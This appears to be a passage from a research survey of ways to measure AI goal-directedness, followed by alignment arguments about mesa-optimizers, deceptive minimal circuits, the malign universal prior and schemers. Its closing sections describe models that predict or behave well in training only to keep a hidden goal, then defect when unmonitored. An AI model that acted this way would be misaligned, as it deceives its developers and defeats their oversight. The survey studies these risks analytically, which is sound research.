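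A reader objected that two different goals could still have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture would not let anyone infer the goal. Kosoy answered that the aim was to produce behaviour that serves the goal, not necessarily to identify it. An assistant with more computing power might then pursue a person's goal better than the person does. Kosoy added that the formal statement was probably false, though another version might work.

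A narrower conjecture in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, in which the prior is fixed, is also false. Under this conjecture, if a policy is AIXI for two computable goals, then around every history one goal is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. But if the optimal policy never takes a certain action, it remains optimal when the goal is changed to give every history containing that action a utility of 0, the lowest possible value.

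A commenter found another counterexample using a specially built machine, whose prior gives probability 3/4 to an environment that returns a matching observation after each action. Two goals both assign more utility to a longer opening run of one particular action and its observation, but at different rates. Always taking that action is optimal for both goals. This policy has a low score because it is so simple, so the example leaves open whether the conjecture holds for policies with infinite scores.

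If an agent's beliefs are also unknown, an observer cannot completely separate them from its goal. Two agents may make the same choices if one considers an outcome half as likely as the other does but values it twice as much. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

Kosoy wants to use ADAM in an AI alignment proposal now called Computational Superimitation. The AI would detect the agents around it, identify its user among them and infer the user's goal. This requires a threshold score above which a system counts as an agent, and Kosoy warns that a badly chosen threshold could lead the AI to serve another creature in the room. The right threshold depends on the reference machine and the size of the penalties. With a threshold of 100,000 bits, the chess network counts as an agent if the penalty for each doubling of computing time is 1,000 bits,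 but not if it is one bit.

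## Measures that fix the set of possible goals in advance

Kosoy's score depends on the choice of reference machine and on the weights given to time and memory. An observer can avoid both choices by deciding in advance which goals to consider and treating them all as equally simple. This makes goal-directedness much easier to compute, but the result then depends on the list of goals, as it did on the reference machine.

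### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the score *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a known utility function U, the calculation has three steps:

1. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
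2. In the environments they study, these policies form a family π_β with a single parameter β, which represents skill. At β = 0 the actions are completely random, and as β grows the policy picks the best action more and more reliably. For a single decision, the probability of an action d is proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]).
3. Choose the β that best predicts the observed policy π, and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

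With n available actions at each decision,

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(action) − log(1/n))],

where the sum runs over all decisions. MacDermott and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor in the first step, because the most random policy makes the fewest additional assumptions. A preference for simplicity therefore remains, but it applies to the agent's mistakes rather than to its goals.

Suppose a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, and it predicts the mouse's moves with an average log probability of −0.50. A uniform guess gets −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be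 negative. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and the score for a goal that the system cannot affect is always 0.

For longer tasks, soft value iteration finds π_β by working backwards from the last step. The method then raises β if the observed policy earns more utility than π_β. If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the method adjusts the network's weights along with β. The score is then the highest that any utility function in the class achieves. The search may miss the best function, so in practice it gives a lower bound on that score.

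MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They varied the length of the goal region from one to four squares and scored the optimal policy for each length.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the task's own reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
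| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the task's own reward mostly fall as the region grows, because more policies do well on an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence of a goal. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the task's own reward does. In the first row, the task's own reward scored higher, so the search probably missed a better function.

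The class of goals matters even more for policies that make mistakes. When the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, it scored 2.4 for the task's reward and 26.1 for the best function found. The low score may come from the model of mistakes. A policy π_β makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the tested agent was just as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else.

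### Adding a variable to the goals

An observer who doesn't know the goal but suspects it concerns certain variables can compute MEG over every utility function of those variables. The table applies this to the mouse, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side.

| What the mouse does | Goals about getting the cheese | Goals about its final position | Goals about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
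| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random, so no goal about cheese alone helps to predict its behaviour. If goals can concern both the cheese and the mouse's final position, its score rises from the minimum to the maximum. Every mouse without randomness then scores 0.69, because the two variables together show what the mouse saw and did. The set of possible goals now includes one that matches the behaviour of each policy, so the score measures only how predictable the mouse is.

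MacDermott and colleagues recognise this danger. Every deterministic policy, they note, is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model on goals about its own text would reveal little. They therefore leave actions out of the variables, but the mouse's position records its action just as well. They also mention penalising complex utility functions, but this would bring back the problem of choosing a language in which to measure complexity.

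Adding goals can never lower a system's MEG score, because MEG keeps only the best one. Orseau and colleagues average over goals instead, so each added goal takes some weight from the others. A large class is therefore more likely to inflate the score under MEG. With a small class, a system may score 0 because the class omits the variable the system optimizes, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

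*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related difficulty about how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a margin or to win within a certain time. In CliffWorld, the measure gives a higher score to the narrow goal of reaching the nearest squares, even when the task rewards all of them. Intermediate goals can also look like final ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some earlier variables, its score for goals about those variables is at least as high as its score for goals about the outcome. A system that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so a high score for tomorrow does not identify the system's final goal.

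### Sampling reward functions

Xu and Rivera ask for how many reward functions a policy is optimal or nearly so. They compare the probability of getting the policy in two ways: by drawing a random reward function and then a policy that is optimal for it, or by drawing a policy at random. The score is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose a mouse can go left into a single room, or right into a corridor that leads to two more. A policy says which way to go at the start and which room to choose in the corridor, so there are four policies, and a random draw picks each with probability 1/4. If each of the three rooms has an independent random reward, the best room is on the right two times out of three. Each policy that goes right is then optimal with probability 1/3, and dividing by 1/4 gives it a score of 4/3. The two policies that go left lead to the same room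 and split its 1/3 probability, so each gets 1/6 and scores 2/3.

Going right scores higher because it keeps more options open. But if the observer draws one reward for each side instead of one for each room, each of the four policies has probability 1/4 and a score of 1. The difference in scores comes from treating the two rooms on the right as separate goals.

Xu and Rivera cannot list every reward function in larger environments, so they generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a policy came from a random reward. By Bayes' rule, G = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

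These measures also include a form of simplicity, by sampling reward functions that reward only a few states or transitions. But sparsity is different from having a short description. On a board of 100 squares, "reward the black squares" is a short rule that rewards 50 squares, while an irregular set of five squares is sparser but takes longer to describe in most programming languages.

In an appendix, Xu and Rivera relate their measure to that of Orseau and colleagues. Giving each utility function a weight, such as 2 to the power of minus a multiple of its length, turns the sampled goals into the agent mixture. Drawing policies at random is a rough substitute for the device mixture, and G corresponds to the odds between the two. Xu and Rivera call the device mixture more elegant. It also favors simple mechanical rules, whereas a random draw gives "always turn right" no more weight than any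 other table of moves. MEG has the same limitation as the random draw, because it compares the goal only with uniform guessing. If the class of goals included turning right, the circling triangle from the grid world would get the maximum score, and no mechanical rule would compete with that goal as an explanation.

The experiments leave it unclear what the classifiers detect. In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy stays in the same state. Xu and Rivera then trained classifiers on policies for Taxi, a simple game about delivering passengers. To test them, they randomly replaced about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place in trained policies. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, which suggests that they responded to movement.

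Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one random token per text. They treated the second method as the counterpart of a sparse reward. A classifier given the models' activations could distinguish the two kinds of model, even when they had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems. This is evidence that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but showing that the trace is a goal would require a further argument. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a negative result from a simpler test, in which classifiers given the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks could not identify which of two tasks each network had learned.

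### Tests that assume one stated goal

Most tests of language models use a much smaller family, which contains only the goal in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

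"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" estimates a model's abilities by testing each part of a task separately. It then scores how far the model gets from the result of random play towards the result that full use of those abilities would give. If random play builds a tower of 14 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm and the model builds 17 cm, the score is 3/4. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

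In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models tasks with up to five blocks. In some tasks, the models had to estimate the blocks' heights from imprecise measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models fell short of a full score, and telling one of them to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

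The low scores show that the models did not do all they could for the stated goal, though they may have had other goals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly. If the family of goals included "build a good tower quickly", measuring each block once might be close to optimal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also score a model against one given goal, but they include an object that might divert it from that goal. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves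 were towards the key.

If reaching the goal square is the only candidate goal, detours to collect keys count as errors. If the set of candidate goals also includes collecting keys, the detours are evidence of a second goal. In another grid, where two routes were equally good but one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. Choosing that route is not an error by the standard of the goal square, so a measure with only that goal cannot detect the preference.

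Other researchers allow a larger set of goals. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues fitted utility functions to language models' choices and found the choices substantially coherent. The functions they could fit cover many possible preferences over the options offered, so they can discover a preference that nobody put in the prompt. *Xeno-Interpretability* points out that such a function can summarise choices without identifying what in the model produces them. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for the internal state directly, but only for the sub-goals a model pursues while writing code.

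### Agents as systems that would adapt

All these measures start from what a system does in a given environment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

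In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It slips in the wrong direction 25 percent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so going right gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse should switch to going left.

Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to the location of the cheese, which shows that it was responding because of the consequences. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that it values its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies decisions and goals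 under certain assumptions, among them that agents respond optimally to every change.

This test needs no prior over goals, but its result depends on where we draw the boundary around the system. Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The policy is fixed once training ends and usually fails the test on its own, but it passes when considered together with its training process.

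Many more things pass the test if the system includes whoever made or chose the object. A bottle cap passes together with its designer, who would have made a larger cap for a larger bottle, and a rock passes together with a plumber who picked it to fit a pipe. The combined system counts as an agent in both cases, but this does not make the cap or the rock an agent. Similarly, evidence that training adapts a network to its rewards does not show that the network would pursue anything by itself.

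The test also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues concede that if the observer omits the variable an agent values, the algorithm may identify one of that variable's causes as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that a causal model of the same mouse can include or omit separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave. The algorithm finds an agent only when the model includes them.

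Even with the boundary and variables fixed, we cannot use the test to determine whether to describe a policy as an agent or a device. A lookup table that listed the right response to every change the mouse could learn about would pass, just as a planner would.

### Whether a relative verdict is an arbitrary one

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement of agency depends on choices like these. It starts from four properties a system must have to count as an agent, and argues that each depends on a commitment the observer makes. Together these commitments form a *reference frame*.

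| Property | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A stick in someone's hand may belong to the person or to the environment |
| It is the source of its actions | The causal variables | The choice of variables in *Discovering Agents* |
| It has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | A broken thermostat may "want" to set the room to 20 degrees |
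| It adapts | Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed policy responds to its inputs, but always in the same way |

The method in *Artificial Empathy* (2026), for example, builds in the first of these choices. It searches an environment for an agent without being told where to look, but it uses a "base agent" as a prior for what agents are like. The experiments use that same base agent as the one to be found, so they do not test how well the method would recognise a different kind of agent.

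Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. They make a good case that an observer has to choose a frame, but they also make the stronger claim that the choice is arbitrary. They say that two plausible choices of causal variables can lead to opposite verdicts, but for adaptation they say only that two frames with opposite verdicts exist, and one of these might be absurd. For example, an observer who counts no change of behaviour as adaptation will find no agents anywhere, but this gives us little reason to doubt that people are agents.

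Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, but people don't consider it arbitrary. Observers who use the same frame get the same velocity, and they can convert it to another frame by a simple formula. Some facts, such as whether two cars collide, are the same in every frame.

Agency is like velocity in that everyone who uses the same frame gets the same result. Everyone who scores the left-going mouse on goals about cheese will get 0. But unlike with velocity, no formula converts that result to another frame. The mouse that always goes left and the mouse that moves at random both score 0 for cheese, but for position the first scores 0.69 and the second scores 0. Finding a mouse's score for position therefore requires a new calculation from its policy.

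Some upper limits on the score hold in every frame of this kind. The random mouse scores 0 whatever variables the observer chooses, and the mouse that goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time never scores more than 0.19, because the observer cannot predict its random mistakes from any goal. But no mouse counts as goal-directed in every frame. Even the mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 if the observer considers only goals about the weather, which the mouse cannot affect.

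Physicists have principles for deciding which reference frames to use. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame for agency, though they suggest that predictive usefulness might be a criterion. A specific practical question can often settle the choice. Someone who wants to know whether a mouse will follow the cheese to a new place should draw the boundary around the mouse and include the cheese among the variables. A developer who wants to know whether a finished network will adapt to new conditions should leave the training process outside the boundary, unless training will continue after release.

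## Whether a preference for short programs favours learned search

The measures above classify existing systems. According to the best-known forecast of which systems training will produce, a learner with a preference for short programs will tend to find mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that run a search with their own objective.

### The compression argument

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues start from the premises that some tasks require a very complex policy and that learning algorithms generally prefer less complex solutions. Together, these conditions favour a compressed form of the policy. A search procedure with a goal is such a form, because it computes each action as needed instead of storing them all. In their example, a program has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, whereas a general pathfinding procedure takes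 few. A learner that selects short programs might therefore find one that solves every maze, even though it trained on only one.

Whether a preference for short programs favours learned search depends on the size of the task. Suppose a system can make four moves in each state, so that a rule table takes 2 bits per state. A planner takes 5,000 bits and its goal another 50, so the planner and goal are shorter than the table if there are more than 2,525 states. On a second machine, which is less convenient for planning, they take 20,050 bits and are shorter only if there are more than 10,025 states. For a task with 5,000 states, the planner and goal are 4,950 bits shorter than the table on the first machine and 10,050 bits longer on the second. For a task with a million states, they are more than 1.9 million bits shorter on both machines.

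The compiler constants limit how far a change of machine can move the crossing point. If they add up to 200,000 bits, it can move by at most 100,000 states. So planners are shorter for sufficiently large tasks on any machine chosen before the task grows, but whether a planner is shorter for one particular task may depend on the machine.

Even the claim about large tasks assumes that the planner stays the same length as the task grows. A planner needs the maze's layout to compute where its moves lead. In the example of Hubinger and colleagues, the program receives the layout as input. If it had to store an irregular grid maze, it would need about 2 bits per cell, one for a possible wall on the right and one for a possible wall below. The table of moves also takes about 2 bits per cell, so the planner would never become shorter than the table. The planner can be shorter when one stored map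 serves many goals. With ten possible destinations, the tables take 20 bits per cell and the map still takes 2, so on the first machine the planner is shorter beyond about 280 cells.

Simple rules are another alternative to search, besides tables. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected. It takes very little code and compares no alternative paths. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules are enough for tic-tac-toe, and that compression would hardly help a classifier trained on random noise. The compression argument gives a good reason to expect that a preference for short programs will exclude large tables, but that preference may select a short rule of thumb instead of a search.

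### An argument from diverse tasks

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument that does not use description length. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total and the environment has N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a model that can do x bits of optimization by itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training divides the rest among the situations, so each situation receives

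(P − f(x))/N + x.

For example, suppose P is a million, finding a search takes 100,000 bits, and the search contributes 20 bits in every situation. With 1,000 situations, each situation gets 1,000 bits without the search and 920 with it. With 100,000 situations, each gets 10 bits without it and 29 with it. The search is worthwhile above 5,000 situations, and the calculation does not use a reference machine.

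Hubinger and colleagues use what they call a toy model, and its weak point is that it assumes every situation needs a completely different policy. If one heuristic works in thousands of situations, training only has to find it once. They also thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search. The Leela chess networks only partly support this, since they look ahead but can prefer another move to an immediate checkmate.

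### What a charge for time does to the crossing point

A penalty on running time favours learners that work out heuristics in advance, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to work against mesa-optimizers. The strength of this effect depends on the form of the penalty. Suppose the planner tries every sequence of ten moves, which takes 4¹⁰ steps, or about a million. A logarithmic penalty adds 20 bits for this search, while a penalty of one unit per step adds 1,048,576. The table below shows how many states a task needs before the planner's program length and time penalty add up to less than the rule table's, ignoring the short time it takes to look up a move.

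| Charge for time | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,525 states | 10,025 states |
| 1 bit per doubling | 2,535 states | 10,035 states |
| 1 unit per step | 526,813 states | 534,313 states |

If the prior penalizes the logarithm of running time, the choice of machine matters far more than the running time. If it penalizes each step, the planner's length hardly matters, but the machine's speed does. A machine that needs ten times as many steps moves the crossing point past five million states.

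Speed priors penalise brute force much more than search in general, because their logarithmic time penalty is small only for efficient searches. Trying every route adds as many bits as writing one down, as with the 40-bit password. But a procedure that visits each cell at most once can solve a maze of a million cells in about a million steps, which adds about 20 bits however long the route is.

### Whether the smallest circuit can have an aim of its own

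A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that each perform one operation. A long computation needs many gates, so selecting the smallest circuit resembles penalizing every step. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer.

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", a program that solves the problem only because this serves some further aim. For instance, a daemon might predict well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit cannot be a daemon. If a daemon reasons about whether to predict well and concludes that it should, a smaller circuit can predict well without that reasoning. The natural way to prove this would be to show how to build a smaller circuit from any daemon, but the daemon's parts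 may be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient method can separate them.

Christiano's intuition applies to reasoning about whether to solve the problem, but not to a search for how to solve it. The researcher Wei Dai illustrated this with human evolution. The smallest circuit that leaves as many descendants as a human does would probably pursue subgoals such as tasty food and allies directly, because deriving them from the goal of having descendants takes more computation. It would then keep pursuing them where they no longer help. Christiano agreed that the intuition does not cover this case.

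Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even Christiano's narrower hope fails, because a small circuit may do its own machine learning. Suppose that hard-coding a policy takes 10,000 gates per task, while a circuit that learns policies from examples takes 10 million gates. Beyond 1,000 tasks, the learning circuit is smaller. Keeping that circuit small favours policies that take little computation to find, which need not be the ones that take the least to run. The penalty on the circuit's computation therefore does not carry over to the policies it finds. If one of those policies is deceptive, the smallest circuit for the whole collection of tasks produces deceptive behaviour.

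The proof establishes little about search because, as a commenter observed, it would work equally well with any other property in place of deception. The conclusion depends on the premise that suitable collections of tasks exist. Rohin Shah doubted this, because a circuit with the right heuristics built in should be faster than one that has to learn them. Hubinger replied that lookup tables do worse when size counts as well as speed, and that it is hard to see what would beat a learning method such as gradient descent at minimising an arbitrary convex function. Shah accepted that a table cannot handle unlimited inputs but still expected good heuristics to do better.

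The same crossing point appears when size is measured in gates instead of bits. A table of answers for every n-bit input takes on the order of 2ⁿ gates, and so does a brute-force search that runs for 2ⁿ steps. Search makes the circuit smaller only if it uses a better method than brute force. Christiano later called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, but left open whether selecting small circuits causes the deception or merely fails to prevent it. If the selection isn't the cause, one could hope to train models to apply the same size penalty to their own internal searches.

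### Training with a fixed amount of computation

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) objects that the compression argument describes human programmers better than it describes gradient descent. Programmers like short code and can often let the computer run longer. At the extreme, this preference leads to bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order and is probably one of the shortest sorting programs. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a network that always does the same amount of computation, such as Vendrov's imagined network with 50 serial steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, or 5 billion in total.

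With a limit of 5 billion operations, the ten-move planner could use only about 4,800 on each of its million sequences, while a network that judges the position directly can use all of them on one judgement. Which plays better depends on the task. Computation carries no penalty up to the limit and is unavailable beyond it, so neither a logarithmic penalty nor a penalty per step describes the choice between them. A shorter program also has no advantage unless training has some further preference for it.

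Vendrov makes several exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have few regularities for heuristics to exploit, so search may have the advantage there. Evolution has to encode a brain in a much smaller genome, which creates pressure to compress, and future training methods may have a similar bottleneck. The argument also covers only processes that compare candidates, and a network could pursue a goal by control, as a thermostat does. Hubinger and colleagues themselves leave open whether a system must search to have a coherent objective.

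Alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that comparing candidates one by one is only the crudest kind of search. Wentworth defines search as any procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems mostly through subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and evaluate few complete plans. General-purpose heuristics can make such a search efficient, and the same procedure can be reused on each subproblem. Vendrov conceded that these heuristics are a strong reason to expect something like A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising options first. But reusing a procedure requires a network that can run the same layers repeatedly, which standard transformers do not do within a single pass.

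This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "search" and partly about which behaviours training tends to produce. One commenter argued that simple behaviours correspond to more settings of the weights, so training is more likely to reach them. A reply gave a counterexample, a model consisting of a single square matrix. Almost all random matrices are invertible and have no description much shorter than the matrix itself, so the simpler ones have hardly any effect on where training ends up.

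### Whether an aim adds bits

A program can search without having an aim beyond its task, and several authors argue that a simplicity prior would penalise such an aim. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and answers questions without pursuing goals. It weighs many theories of the world by their length and by how well they predict. A theory with a hidden agenda would contain extra instructions. Ten extra bits reduce a theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024 (2¹⁰), and an elaborate agenda would need many more. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the network that draws conclusions from the theories never has enough computing power, so any it uses on secret plans makes its predictions worse.

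Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a similar argument from simplicity about systems that learn to imitate people. One worry is that an imitator may learn "achieve X optimally" because it is a shorter description than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a model has to fit all the data. A model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few needs a description of the human plus a description of the exceptions, which makes it longer than a model that only imitates the human.

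They also consider a search inside the imitator that chooses what to compute next in order to predict well. It could treat its choices as affecting only the current computation, or as affecting a computer on Earth and, through it, the rest of the world. Both models fit its past experience, because its choices have never visibly affected the outside world before a computation finished. The second model is longer because it needs extra bits to specify what would have happened if the search had chosen differently. The imitator may need a detailed model of Earth to predict people, but that model does not include this information.

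These arguments are about how much longer a working program becomes when an aim is added to it. That is the right comparison if the aim has to be written into the program, but Christiano's argument about the universal prior concerns programs in which nobody writes it in.

### Agents inside the universal prior

The universal prior includes every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points out that very few bits can specify a universe with simple laws, as the Game of Life shows. Christiano's argument then goes as follows:

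1. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve. The program contains only the laws of physics, so their goals add nothing to its length.
2. The beings discover that their physics is simple and conclude that they may be part of somebody's universal prior.
3. They work out which observations people elsewhere are likely to feed into such a prior before making important decisions.
4. They arrange for their universe to output those observations, so that the program gains weight by predicting well.
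5. At a decisive moment they output something else, in order to influence the decision.

The rival honest program simulates our universe and reads out what a certain camera sees. It has to specify the camera among all the places in the universe, including the insides of stars. The beings care only about places where someone makes important decisions, which narrows the choice. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025), the question is roughly whether the laws of the beings' universe take more bits to specify than this narrowing saves.

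Cohen and Hutter respond with a third program, which leaves out the beings and draws directly from whatever distribution over important places they would use. They consider this program much simpler. They also note that the beings have to specify the right camera within the world they choose, just as the honest program does. The following lengths are invented to illustrate the dispute.

| Part of the program | Honest | With agents | Direct |
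|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of our universe | 400 bits | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Which camera | 300 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| The agents' universe and its output | 0 | 150 bits | 0 |
| The agents choose to do this | 0 | 7 bits | 0 |
| Definition of an important place | 0 | 0 | 100 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 657 bits | 600 bits |

The program with agents is 43 bits shorter than the honest one but 57 bits longer than the direct one. On another machine, the agents' universe and its output might take 60 bits instead of 150. If nothing else changes, the program with agents then takes 567 bits, which is 33 fewer than the direct one and gives it more than 8 billion times the prior weight. The two machines differ by only 90 bits on this item, well within Kolmogorov's estimate for reasonable machines. Christiano expects the direct program to be long because it has to describe the universal prior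 in the prior's own language, which may take more bits than describing a simple universe. Nobody has calculated either length for a real machine.

Changing the universal machine does not remove the agents altogether. If there are computable universes with life in them, every universal machine can simulate them, so every universal prior gives the programs that do so some weight. A different machine may favour different agents. It can also change whether the agents outweigh the honest and direct programs, and the argument holds only if they do.

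The 7 bits in the table come from an exchange between Christiano and Michael Cohen under *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano argued that if a civilisation has only a 1 percent chance of trying to influence the prior, its program loses just 7 bits. Cohen objected that beings with goals do not normally choose their projects at random. He also doubted that they could control the output, since they cannot observe how the machine turns their universe into a string. If the machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, and guessing the right one carries a penalty of about 127 bits.

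Christiano answered that the honest program needs an output rule too, and that very few rules read a particular camera. The beings can ignore rules that produce only noise and send their message through many channels at once. This is a fair reply to the claim that they could have no influence, but it does not show that their share of the rules is larger than the camera's. Whether it is larger again depends on how the machine handles its output.

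Cohen and Hutter add that if the program with agents really were the simplest, we should believe that something like Descartes' demon is feeding us our own observations. Wyeth used to find a similar point persuasive but now sees a difference between people and the universal prior. People know that whoever makes a prediction is part of the world. The universal prior does not include this assumption, so it gives receiving data from a robot's sensors as low a probability as a person would give to waking up as a robot. This low probability gives the agents' program an advantage. A prior that gave more weight to data from a predictor's sensors would give the honest program much of the same advantage.

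Michael Cohen also co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which cites Christiano's argument and calls for more research on it. The two accounts of a simplicity prior compare different things.

| | Christiano | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | All programs | Causal models in which each variable has few direct causes |
| Origin of the agent | It evolves in a simulated universe | It requires additions to a theory |
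| Comparison | A simulated universe against the bits needed to locate a camera | One theory with and without extra instructions |
| Computing time | Free | Scarce |

Both calculations can be correct. Ten unnecessary bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without them, but this does not by itself exclude a different, shorter theory that happens to contain agents. Bengio and colleagues can exclude such a theory by restricting the model family or by limiting computing time, since simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps.

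The guarantee of good long-run prediction offers no protection either. If the honest program is 700 bits long, the guarantee allows the universal prior up to 700 bits of extra loss. Assigning the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the prior could make about 70 such errors. Agents could cause these errors only when they matter most. Wyeth lists further obstacles for the agents, such as the bits needed to specify a late moment in their universe's history, and guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

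In the discussion of that post, one commenter suggested limiting the programs' length and running time, which preserves a similar guarantee relative to the programs that remain. Another replied that the time limit would usually exclude our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes too much computation. The best remaining program might be an efficient learning method with its own prior. Whether it contained agents would then depend on that inner prior, which the outer limit does not control, just as a penalty on circuit size does not control the policies a learning circuit finds.

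## Simplicity and counting arguments about deceptive models

In Christiano's argument about the universal prior, the beings inside a program supply accurate predictions until a false one serves their purposes. A trained network could follow the same strategy without any simulated universe. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training in order to keep a goal that its developers did not intend. If it misbehaved, training would change its weights and might remove that goal. Once nobody is training or checking it, it no longer has a reason to behave well.

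*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares schemers with other models that would score just as well in training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each episode (a separate run of the task). The model might want coins, something that always accompanies coins in training (such as shiny objects), or the reward itself. A schemer might want as much gold as possible over all time, and collect coins now so that training doesn't change this goal. The two main reasons people give for expecting schemers are that they may be simpler than the alternatives and that there may be more of them.

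### Rewriting a network as a program

In a 2022 talk, Hubinger measured a network's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. Carlsmith calls this *re-writing simplicity*. One imagines replacing the weights with a program that works in the same way, in a language such as Python, and measures the program. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, would allow any program with the same output. Hubinger's simplified analysis divides the program into three parts:

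length = world model + optimisation procedure + goal.

Hubinger assumes that every candidate has the same world model and the same optimisation procedure, so only the length of the goal matters. A model that pursues the intended goal has to contain that goal, which may be long if it amounts to "act in accordance with human values". Almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to do well in training, so a learner that prefers short programs can pick the shortest of these goals.

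The assumption about equal parts is doubtful. A schemer also has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and when to stop behaving well. Carlsmith thinks this may take extra code as well as extra running time, especially if the network has no distinct place to store a goal. The intended goal may also have a short description. Hubinger has suggested elsewhere that the goal of predicting the next word accurately is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals.

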